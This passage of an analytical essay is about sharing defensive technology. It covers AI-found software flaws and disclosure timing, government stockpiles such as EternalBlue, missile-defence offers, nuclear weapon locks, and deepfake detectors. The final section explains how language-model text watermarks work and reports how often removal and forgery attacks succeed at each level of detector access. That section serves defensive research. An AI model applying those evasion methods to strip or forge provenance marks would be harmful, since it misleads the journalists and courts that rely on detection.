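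AI seems to be raising the rate at which different people find the same flaw. In April 2026, Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that researchers using AI were flooding OpenStack, an open-source system for running cloud services, with reports. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find what an AI had found, and to stop keeping such reports secret while volunteers worked on a fix. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before the agreed publication date. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, was seeing duplicate reports within days. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws were reported more than once.

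These are impressions from people who handle the reports, and not everyone shares them. ROI AI (2026), a participant in the same discussion, had sent about a dozen flaws to one large project without hearing that any was a duplicate. Duplicate rates near a third also occurred before AI tools were common, when the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd found duplicates for 28% of flaws in its second-highest severity category. But several large projects are reporting the same change, and it has an obvious cause, since people who give similar models the same code tend to get similar answers.

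If so, secrecy is losing value for everyone who holds undisclosed flaws, including governments. A 90-day wait before disclosure also becomes harder to defend when someone else may find the same flaw within a week. But dropping the wait would give attackers a description of the flaw before a patch existed. Bagnall argues that AI makes it more important for everyone to patch at the same moment because it turns patches into exploits so quickly. A shorter deadline makes sense for software makers who can meet it, but many volunteer projects can't. Anthropic sets deadlines for the flaws it finds through Project Glasswing, but Garrity counted more than 150 flaws that had passed their deadlines without being published.

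### Flaws that governments keep

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a committee of United States government agencies decides whether to report a zero-day or keep it secret. The committee weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and policing against the danger to people who use the software. The White House revived the process in 2014 and published its rules in 2017. The rules lean towards disclosure but allow exceptions, for example where an agreement with a foreign partner or a private seller forbids it.

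Outsiders can tell little about how well the review process works. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. According to a short government report released in 2025, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, ten of which they had reviewed in an earlier year. The report did not include the number they kept. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if flaws last long enough and others rediscover them rarely enough, a committee acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose flaws from the NSA's stock.

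That reasoning leaves out theft. The NSA had an exploit called EternalBlue that could take control of Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years, which is within the normal lifespan Ablon and Bogart found. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools, and the agency warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May someone used it to launch WannaCry, the worm that disrupted hospitals across England. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

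By then the patch had been available for 59 days, so the NSA's warning protected everyone who had updated. Earlier disclosure would have given the rest more time, but they might not have used it. Some were running versions of Windows so old that Microsoft had stopped issuing free fixes for them, and it made an exception only after the attack. In June another worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit and spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, and Western governments attributed the worm to Russia's military.

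One country benefited from keeping EternalBlue, but many were harmed, including close allies. The choice between using and reporting a flaw depends partly on whether a government counts harm to people abroad, which the American debate usually leaves out. The value of p must also include the chance of theft. According to Herr and colleagues, one of five serious flaws in the collection that the Shadow Brokers published had already turned up in other attackers' hands. Because of the theft, the NSA lost all five instead of only the one that had been rediscovered.

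### Laws that require reports to the state

Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide software or network equipment there to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, whether or not anyone has used the flaws in an attack. Researchers need the authorities' agreement to publish a flaw before a fix exists, and may not pass unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

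An early case showed how requiring companies to report flaws to the government conflicts with coordinated disclosure. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, and followed standard practice by telling the volunteers who maintain it. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not told the ministry promptly.

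The government presents the rule as a way to get flaws fixed quickly. Critics suspect that it also gives China's spies flaws to exploit. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained part of a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. This evidence is circumstantial, because nobody outside those agencies can follow a particular report from the ministry to an attack. But anyone who reports a flaw to a company covered by the rule can expect the ministry to know about it within two days, usually long before a patch exists. An AI developer that reports thousands of flaws faces this problem on a much larger scale.

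The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a similar-sounding duty since 11 September 2026. Makers of digital products sold in the EU must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first deadline is shorter than China's, but the duty covers only serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. At least one attacker already knows about those flaws, so a report gives a spy agency less new information and is more urgent for defenders. China's rule covers flaws that may be known only to the finder and the maker.

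The narrower rule still worried many security specialists. In 2023 dozens of them signed an open letter warning that European governments would hold a collection of reports on unpatched flaws, which thieves would want to steal and intelligence agencies might want to use. They asked lawmakers to ban agencies from using the reports for spying or attacks. The final law lets the authorities delay sharing a report when sharing it would be dangerous.

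### Microsoft's advance notice to security firms

Since 2008 Microsoft has given selected security companies details of flaws before it releases the patches. Members of this scheme, the Microsoft Active Protections Program, use the time to update their products to detect attacks, so that customers have some protection before they install the patches. The scheme is an early form of differential access, and Microsoft has accepted companies from many countries, including China.

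In 2012 a Chinese member of Microsoft's programme leaked information about a flaw in the feature that lets people control a Windows computer remotely. The researcher Luigi Auriemma had found the flaw and sent in code to demonstrate it. Microsoft released a patch on 13 March, and within days an attack program appeared on a Chinese website. Auriemma recognised in it the data he had written for his report. Microsoft traced the leak to Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, expelled the company for breaking its confidentiality agreement and tightened its controls, but kept other Chinese members in the programme.

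Suspicion returned in July 2025, when attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They broke into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers, said members of the programme had received details on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July, a day before it released the patch.

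The timing suggests a leak but does not prove one. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a contest in Berlin in May, so other people knew it was possible. Microsoft's first patch was also incomplete, and attackers who studied it could find ways around it. This may explain the much larger wave of break-ins later in July.

In August, Microsoft confirmed that, without waiting for proof, it had stopped giving demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These members now get a general written description at the same time as the patch. The change is narrower than expulsion and addresses both dangers, because a company can't give criminals or its own government code it never received. It also means that Chinese customers of those companies get protection later than other people do.

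Microsoft's response in 2025 also differed from its response in 2012, when it could limit the punishment to DPTech because that company had broken an agreement. If a law requires every member in a country to report flaws to the state, any single company's honesty matters much less.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to restrict exports of attack tools. In December 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added systems connected with "intrusion software" to their control list. They were responding to European companies that had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, which used them against dissidents and journalists.

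The definition covered software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or run instructions supplied from outside. The new controls applied to systems for creating, operating or delivering such software and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself. This exclusion was meant to protect ordinary users, whose infected computers might otherwise have counted as exports when taken across a border.

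Security researchers objected that the wording covered their own work. Researchers often write an exploit to show that a flaw is real, and explaining to a foreign software maker how it works could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. A company might need a licence even to let its own engineers in two countries discuss an exploit. The complaints grew when the United States proposed strict rules in 2015. Google said that it might have to apply for tens of thousands of licences. The same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it could not be sure of complying with Japan's version of the controls. Researchers would have demonstrated flaws at the contest so that makers could fix them.

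The danger was delay, because a licence that takes weeks uses up much of a 90-day deadline and comes too late to help against an attack already under way. The surveillance companies, by contrast, had lawyers and made a small number of valuable sales, and some obtained licences. Italy gave one of them, Hacking Team, a general permit to export to dozens of countries and withdrew it only in 2016.

The US government abandoned its proposal after receiving hundreds of mostly critical comments, and took the issue back to its Wassenaar partners. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the software controls to tools that command intrusion software, and excluded products that only deliver updates.

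The United States introduced its own version in March 2022, with a further exception for most exports of security tools. Exporters still need a licence for many sales to government users in countries such as China and Russia. Under the revised controls, whether someone needs a licence therefore depends on why they are sending the information and who will receive it.

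## Offers to share missile defences and nuclear weapon locks

Defences against nuclear missiles can be more dangerous to share than a software patch, which protects whoever installs it and threatens only spies and criminals, because a country that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to attack. Washington and Moscow discussed sharing missile defences on and off for three decades but never did. However, in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, an American official publicly described the new locks on US nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them.

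### Why a shield can threaten

During the Cold War, neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, but each could retaliate by destroying the attacker's cities, so neither attacked. A country with good missile defences has less to fear from retaliation, because it could destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground in a surprise attack and rely on its defences to stop the few that survived.

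Suppose, for illustration, two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and every warhead that reaches the other side's missile bases destroys 0.9 warheads there on average. A surprise attack with all 1,000 leaves the other side 100 to fire back, which is enough to deter such an attack. If the attacker has a shield that stops nine warheads in ten, only 10 of the 100 get through. The other side would need 1,900 warheads to get 100 through again, so it has a strong reason to build more.

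Whether sharing the shield solves this problem depends on what the shield covers:

| Who has a shield | What it covers | Warheads that hit the attacker in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | – | 100 |
| The attacker only | Cities | 10 |
| Both sides | Cities only | 10 |
| Both sides | Cities and missile bases | 91 |

If both shields cover only cities, each side can strike first and expect weak retaliation. If they also cover missile bases, the surprise attack mostly fails. Only 100 of the 1,000 attacking warheads arrive, the victim keeps 910, and 91 of those get through when it retaliates. A shield that runs out of interceptors after stopping 90 warheads gives the same four results. An offer to share a shield could therefore make sense in theory if both sides received the same protection at the same time.

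*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the wider problem. In a *security dilemma*, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain once needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, so those countries had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

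Two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is the offence–defence balance. When defence costs less than attack, Jervis argues, arms races tend to die down, because each side can answer an increase with a smaller one. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts are clearly defensive because they can't be used to invade a neighbour. Anti-aircraft missiles are harder to classify because they can also support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

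Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence looks the same as attack** | Most dangerous: arms races and pressure to strike first | A dilemma remains, but states can often all be fairly secure |
| **Defence looks different from attack** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Safest |

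Nuclear weapons can reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". When neither side can protect its people, missiles aimed at cities are defensive, because a state could credibly threaten to use them only in reply to an attack. If a state could shield its own cities, it would be freer to change the existing order by force, so that kind of missile defence is offensive. Some arms-control specialists therefore opposed missile defences around cities but accepted them around missile bases, the same distinction as between 10 and 91 in the example above. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 applied this reasoning by limiting each superpower to a small number of interceptors at fixed sites.

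Holding only defensive weapons does not prove that a state is peaceful. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence has a clear advantage, every state adopts defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to distinguish itself from aggressive ones. An offer to give a rival missile defences would be a concession of that size.

### Reagan's offer to the Soviet Union

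President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on 23 March 1983. In the *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), he said the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but that he wanted to replace it with defences that could destroy missiles in flight. He acknowledged that combining such defences with offensive missiles could look like preparation for aggression.

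Six days later, Reagan told reporters that, as a remedy, a future president could offer the Soviets "that same defensive weapon" once it existed, to show that nobody needed to keep the missiles. A reporter asked whether the United States might share its research from the start, through a joint venture. Reagan said he hadn't given that any thought, according to the Reagan Library's transcript (1983).

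Reagan kept returning to the idea, and his officials had to work out what it meant. The Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council* (1986) lists tasks for the administration, the last of which was to "figure out a way to share the benefits of strategic defense" as the president wanted. Others were to secure support for the programme in Congress that would outlast Reagan's time in office and to avoid commitments that would restrict it. The minutes in the National Security Archive's *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1986) record that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed any bargaining over SDI. Weinberger's *Memorandum for the Record* (1986), written after a discussion that June, describes an offer to share the defence with the Soviets and the world, as protection against missiles built by other countries, once the United States knew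 that the system worked.

Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, then set conditions for any sharing scheme in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The scheme had to comply with existing policy on technology transfer, be technically workable and resist countermeasures. It also could not add more to the cost of the defence than the United States would gain from having one. Since existing policy was to keep advanced technology away from the Soviet Union, these conditions made it hard to hand over equipment. Officials also studied whether the two countries could share control of a defence, which might have protected the Soviet Union without giving it the designs.

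Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the first afternoon, Reagan offered a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of its missile defences as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. He said that giving away the products of high technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan answered that he would abandon the missile defence project himself if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

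Reagan tried again the next morning, proposing a binding treaty to share research, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session. He said that the United States would keep its word out of self-interest, because the technology would threaten nobody if everyone had it. Gorbachev wanted to strengthen the ABM Treaty instead. He believed earlier leaders had signed it after concluding that a race to build defences would make it impossible to reduce nuclear arms.

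In the last session the two men came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted that SDI tests stay in the laboratory for those ten years, and Reagan refused. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan said that critics would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people, while Gorbachev expected people in Moscow to call him a fool. Reagan's offer to share the finished shield was too weak to persuade Gorbachev to accept American tests in space. Those tests would have mattered much less to Gorbachev if he had believed that he would receive the shield.

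### Why the offer failed

Reagan probably meant what he said. A War on the Rocks review of the declassified records finds strong evidence that he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. But his sincerity could not make the offer credible, because the promise would have to be kept years after he left office and, as Jervis had observed, leaders cannot bind their successors. The offer also included nothing the Soviets could use immediately. Joint research, which Reagan had not considered in 1983, would at least have let them see early whether the Americans were keeping their promise.

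Another objection was that sharing would expose the shield's weaknesses. A country with a copy of a missile defence can learn how it distinguishes warheads from decoys and how many targets it can track at once, then design missiles to get past it. Reagan's plan to eliminate missiles would have only partly addressed this, because he also wanted the shield as insurance against a country that secretly kept some. If the Soviet Union had done so, its engineers could have used what they knew about the shield to defeat it.

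Soviet officials also feared that SDI could be used offensively, with lasers in orbit striking targets on the ground. Reagan replied that ballistic missiles already did this faster and more reliably. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist at Reykjavik, also thought such lasers extremely difficult to build and not worth the cost, according to a Soviet interpreter's memoir quoted by the Office of the Historian. The danger to satellites was more realistic. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failing American satellite with an interceptor designed to stop missiles. Reagan recalled in his *Statement on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan) that he had repeatedly pledged nobody would use SDI offensively, but the pledge did not change the equipment's capabilities.

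### Smaller attempts after the Cold War

In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, Russian President Boris Yeltsin proposed a global missile defence that would use both countries' technology. He and President George H. W. Bush agreed that June to explore a "Global Protection System" against small attacks, with a shared warning centre and joint technical work. The plan would probably have required changes to the ABM Treaty. Bill Clinton became president the following January, and his administration let the talks lapse because it preferred to keep the treaty unchanged.

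In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to something much more modest, a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would work side by side and exchange data from their early-warning systems. This was meant to keep either country from mistaking a harmless launch for an attack. Russia had briefly feared an attack in 1995, when its radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket. The two countries had already run a temporary centre in Colorado around New Year 2000, in case computer faults caused false alarms. The permanent centre never opened, as negotiators disagreed over whether Russia could tax the American equipment and who would be liable for accidents. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 left less goodwill for settling these disputes.

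This effort failed even though sharing the data posed few of the dangers of sharing an interceptor. Launch warnings do not enable anyone to build a shield, and fewer false alarms would have made both countries safer. But no official on either side had a pressing reason to resolve the legal disputes.

NATO and Russia tried again to cooperate on missile defence in November 2010, when NATO was planning to defend Europe against missiles from the Middle East. Russia proposed a joint system in which each side would shoot down missiles crossing its own sector. NATO's members did not want to depend on Russia to protect them, so they suggested separate systems that would exchange data. Russia also asked for a legally binding promise that NATO's system would not be used against Russian missiles, but the United States refused.

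The US Congress restricted what officials could offer. A law passed in December 2011 required the president to notify Congress 60 days before sharing classified missile-defence information with Russia. Later laws barred officials from giving Russia the technology that guides interceptors into their targets, or an interceptor's speed when its engine burns out. That speed would have been especially useful for reassuring Russia, since it helps show whether an interceptor can catch a long-range missile, but it would also help a missile designer work out how to outrun the interceptor. NATO suspended practical cooperation in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

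### Israel's refusal to send Iron Dome to Ukraine

Even a defence against short-range rockets, which has no effect on nuclear deterrence, can be hard to share. Israel's Iron Dome system shoots down rockets and drones. Ukraine asked for it after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, partly to stop drones that Iran had supplied to Russia. In June 2023 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, ruled out sending it. According to The Jewish Press (2023), he told *The Wall Street Journal* that a captured system could reach Iran, where engineers might take it apart, and that Israel might then face "Israeli systems used against Israel".

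Russian forces did capture Western weapons in Ukraine, and CNN had reported that March that Russia had sent some of them to Iran. Iran would have needed years and considerable industrial capacity to copy Iron Dome. It could have used knowledge of the system's limits much sooner, for example by designing rockets to evade it or by telling its allies how many to fire at once. Israel also had other reasons to refuse. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu rules out giving Ukraine Iron Dome anti-missile system* mentions its wish to preserve relations with Moscow, and Israel needed every battery it had. It is therefore hard to say how much the fear of a leak mattered by itself.

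Jacob Nagel, a former Israeli national security adviser, defended the refusal but suggested that Israel send sensors and an early-warning system to give Ukrainians time to take cover. He also pointed out that the United States was withholding its Patriot air-defence system for similar reasons. The United States later reversed that decision, and Ukraine received its first Patriots in April 2023. The two governments could weigh the same risk differently because Iran's rockets threatened Israeli cities directly, whereas a compromised Patriot was a less immediate danger to Americans.

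### Locks for nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In 1960, American legislators touring NATO bases found US nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft and guarded by a single American soldier. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe. The first were simple combination locks, and later electronic versions also disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

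A lock on a nuclear weapon does not weaken deterrence the way a missile defence does. A government with the codes can still retaliate, so its rival has no new reason to fear a surprise attack or build more missiles. Both sides gain if a rogue officer or a terrorist can't fire a weapon. An unauthorised Soviet launch would probably have hit the United States, so Americans had a direct interest in how well Soviet locks worked.

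John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the American locks at a conference in Michigan in December 1962. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. The Soviet Union later used coded locks, though it is uncertain how much these hints influenced it. Describing the idea did the United States almost no harm, because someone who knows that a weapon has a lock still needs the code.

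Sharing locks also had risks. A government that trusted its locks might spread its weapons among more units or keep them ready to fire. As the technology improved, engineers built the locks deeper into the warhead, so explaining a lock could reveal how the warhead worked. Recipients had to worry that the supplier had hidden a way to disable their weapons.

### General ideas and detailed know-how

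In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked when the United States had been able to share nuclear safety and security technology. He compared its dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Pakistan around the turn of the century, and Russia after the Cold War. The usual political explanation is that states help when they fear an accident more than they fear strengthening a rival. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology also matters.

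General ideas are easy to share. After hearing in a speech that a weapon can have a lock, a competent engineer can work out how to build one without seeing the American design. Detailed know-how is harder to share because much of it is *tacit*, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. To pass it on, specialists have to work together, look at each other's equipment and discuss real problems, and each conversation might reveal a secret. Ding finds that these transfers work when scientists on both sides already trust each other enough to judge what they can safely discuss.

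American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a 1994 agreement let them exchange methods for keeping warheads safe and secure. Their scientists came from similar institutions, had comparable experience and met repeatedly for years. When China asked about coded locks in the early 1990s, however, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that the answer would reveal too much about American warheads. Contacts between American and Chinese laboratories were newer and less equal. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and took part in the exchanges with both countries, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to the field and was eager to learn, while the United States was well ahead. The Chinese programme ended in the late 1990s amid American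 accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million helping to guard Pakistan's arsenal, *The New York Times* reported in 2007. It provided training, helicopters and night-vision equipment but withheld its locks, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials feared that American locks would contain a hidden off switch, and they developed their own. As in Israel's case, the supplier found a less revealing way to help, although fences and guards can't replace locks when a guard is the one trying to steal a weapon.

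Four cases are too few to show which factor was decisive, and trust between scientists is hard to separate from relations between their governments. Russia was weak and friendly in the early 1990s, which made cooperation easier whether or not the scientists trusted each other. Trust between scientists also does not protect a programme when governments fall out. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official work there. NTI (2026), a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, still held unofficial talks at the centre in July.

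RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI. The United States might again have an interest in making a competitor safer, and early contact between specialists could make later cooperation possible. But technical help with safety might also improve Chinese AI systems, so RAND suggests that discussing how to manage risks and report incidents may be safer. This resembles McNaughton's approach of sharing an idea while keeping the engineering secret.

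### Where software differs

If Israel had sent an Iron Dome battery to Kyiv, it would have had one fewer at home. Copying a software patch costs almost nothing, and its maker loses no protection by giving it away. Even giving others access to a large AI model uses only computing time. Scarcity is therefore a much weaker reason to refuse to share defensive AI. But easy copying also helps thieves, because someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it, whereas Iran would have needed factories to reproduce a captured interceptor.

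Software also weakens Ding's distinction between ideas and know-how. Nuclear engineers had to teach one another in person, which gave governments time to watch and stop an exchange. The weights of a flaw-finding model already contain much of the skill it took to build it, so a recipient can use them without meeting the people who trained it. The transfer depends less on years of trust between scientists, and ending the relationship no longer stops the recipient from using the model.

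Secrecy matters for longer in missile defence than in software. A government may keep an interceptor in service for decades, and fixing a weakness can mean replacing equipment at many bases, so an enemy that learns of the weakness can exploit it for years. A patch can fix a software weakness much sooner, which makes openness safer for software than for missile defences.

Reagan and Gorbachev expected inspectors to watch the destruction of missiles and count the rest. Software is harder to verify, because no inspector can confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a file, or tell from outside whether it is using a flaw-finding model to repair its own systems or to attack other people's. In Jervis's terms, defence and attack look the same. Verification is easier if the model's owner supervises access, because the owner can watch for misuse and stop it, which no exporter of missiles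 could do. Supervised access was an option when China asked to use Mythos, though China would have had to let a foreign company see which of its systems were weak.

Nuclear deterrence works because few states can attack and each can tell roughly where a missile came from. Software has far more attackers, including criminals who hide their identity and have no cities to retaliate against. A country that fixes flaws in its hospitals' computers is mainly protecting them from such attackers, and its rivals do not need those computers to stay vulnerable to deter a war. A government that sends patches to a rival gives up some chances to spy but does not expose itself to a first strike.

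## Deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector can stop working once forgers have studied it, because they can change their fakes until it no longer recognises them. This makes it different from a software patch, which keeps working after attackers have studied it because the flaw it fixes is gone. Anyone who builds a detector therefore has to weigh how many journalists, courts and ordinary viewers need it against the chance that forgers will use it too.

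### How detection works

Some detectors look for traces that AI generation leaves. In a faked video, teeth may disappear or hair may blend into a hat. In a faked recording, the mix of frequencies may be unnatural. These detectors are usually *classifiers*, neural networks trained on many examples of fake and genuine media. A classifier can check a file from any source, but it does badly on kinds of fakes that were missing from its training.

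A *watermark* is a hidden signal that an AI company adds to whatever its generator produces. Google's SynthID changes an image too slightly for people to notice, and a matching program reads the signal. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version Google offers to partners detected 99.98% of marked images after everyday changes such as compression, at a setting that wrongly flags about 0.1% of unmarked images.

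Text has no pixels to alter, so the watermark affects the choice of words. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, describe a common method. A secret key and the preceding few tokens (words or parts of words) assign each possible next token a random-looking number r between 0 and 1. The model then favours tokens with a high r, in a way that doesn't change how often it uses each token on average. Anyone with the key can recompute r for every token in a text and add up the score:

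S = Σ −ln(1 − r)

Each token in unwatermarked text adds 1 to the score on average, so a 400-token text scores about 400. Only about one in 1,000 such texts scores above 465, so a higher score suggests a watermark. Short texts give much weaker evidence.

A generator, camera or editing program can also attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The maker signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature without that key. But the record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot or an upload can remove it.

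Watermarks and signed records help only when the maker of a file uses them. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many image generators have little incentive to mark their output, so an unmarked image may be a photograph or come from one of those generators.

### What a forger learns from each method

Signed records are the safest to check in public, because verifying a signature doesn't help anyone forge one. A forger can delete the record, but could do so even if checking were private.

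Classifiers are much more vulnerable to forgers. *The Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) compares several levels of access to a detector. If a trained classifier is free to download, skilled forgers can use it to train a generator that defeats it, and others can then use that generator. If the developer publishes only the design, a forger also needs the data and computing power to train a copy.

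A forger with unlimited queries may be able to evade a detector even if the classifier stays secret. Suppose the detector misses one in every 1,000 altered versions of a fake. A forger who keeps submitting new versions will get one through after 1,000 attempts on average. Social networks can create this problem without offering anyone a detector, because a forger can post variations and see which ones the network labels. Delaying the labels gives the forger less to learn from, but leaves the fake unlabelled for longer.

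A watermark detector can help attackers in two ways. It can help with *removal*, which makes AI output look unmarked, and with *forgery*, which adds an AI company's watermark to something its model did not make, for example to discredit a genuine video. In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music-industry group, invited the public to test its watermarks against an online detector. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarking 3D scenes, the group kept its methods secret, but attackers could often evade detection by studying the detector's results.

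Many watermarks are vulnerable even without such help. In a 2024 contest, the team that placed fifth of 65 removed the marks from all 150 test images, according to *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025). *MarkNull* (2026) reports that SynthID also failed badly against advanced attacks in a 20-image test using Google's public checker.

To find out how much a public detector adds to this danger, Milis and colleagues attacked text watermarks with different levels of access. These are the success rates against the basic method described above:

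| Access to the detector | Removal by rewording the text | Removal by changing 10% of the words | Forgery by changing 10% of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes-or-no answers | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for each token | 99.9% | 72.2% | 56.3% |

Yes-or-no answers from a detector help an attacker only a little, since one willing to reword the whole text can usually remove the watermark without them. Detailed scores are far more dangerous because they make forgery practical. An overall confidence score is nearly as revealing, since an attacker can change the text slightly and see how the score moves. These results are for text and may not hold for images, but they suggest that the detail in a detector's output can matter more than the number of people using it.

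Milis and colleagues also tested a compromise with two keys. The model picks each token with one key or the other at random, and the company publishes a detector for only one of them. In untouched text, both keys give similar scores. An attacker guided by the public detector mainly changes the public score, so the company can spot the gap between the two. The strongest forgery attack passed the watermark test on almost every text, but comparing the scores caught most of the forgeries. But only the company can make that comparison, so a journalist with a forged text would still need its help.

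Cryptographers want a stronger property that *DHMark* (2026) calls public verifiability, meaning that anyone can check a mark but only the issuer can create one. Existing schemes of this kind work poorly after someone edits the text. For images, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) offers a watermark designed to survive an attacker who has many marked images and can send the detector a batch of queries. An attacker who can adjust each query after seeing the previous answer is harder to stop.

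### The detection dilemma

A detector becomes easier to evade as more people can use it, a problem Leibowicz and colleagues call the *detection dilemma*. They consulted ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work. Wide access lets forgers test their fakes before releasing them, but narrow access may leave a local newspaper or a court to judge a video with no technical help. Too much secrecy also slows research, because fewer people can find a detector's weaknesses or improve it.

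The proposal would match access to the stakes. A few trusted organisations would hold the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, for example on a video that could start a riot or change an election. Civil society groups would vet journalists and give them monitored access to weaker versions, with a limit on the number of queries. These groups could refer the most serious cases for checking with the stronger tools. This is differential access with an added limit on how often the strongest detectors are used, because each published verdict helps forgers work out what those detectors can catch.

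Tiered access would do more to stop amateurs than to stop governments. An intelligence agency could steal a reporter's password or build a similar detector itself. But most forgers depend on tools that other people make, so keeping a detector away from those toolmakers may protect it for a useful period. Retraining can restore a detector's accuracy after toolmakers learn to evade it, but the new version will face the same problem.

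Watermarks are harder to fix. Gowal and colleagues note that Google can update the SynthID detector at any time but cannot change the watermarks on images already in circulation. New versions of the detector must still recognise the old watermarks and may inherit their weaknesses.

### How well classifiers perform

Classifiers have long done better in the laboratory than in use. In 2020 Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge offered $1 million in prizes for the best detectors. Competitors trained their systems on videos that Facebook had made, and Facebook ranked them on videos from its users. The system that did best on Facebook's own videos was right about 83% of the time on those videos but 57% of the time on the users' videos, and it fell to 905th place. The winner was right about 65% of the time on the users' videos, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody had designed the users' videos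 to fool these detectors, so a determined forger would probably have lowered the scores further.

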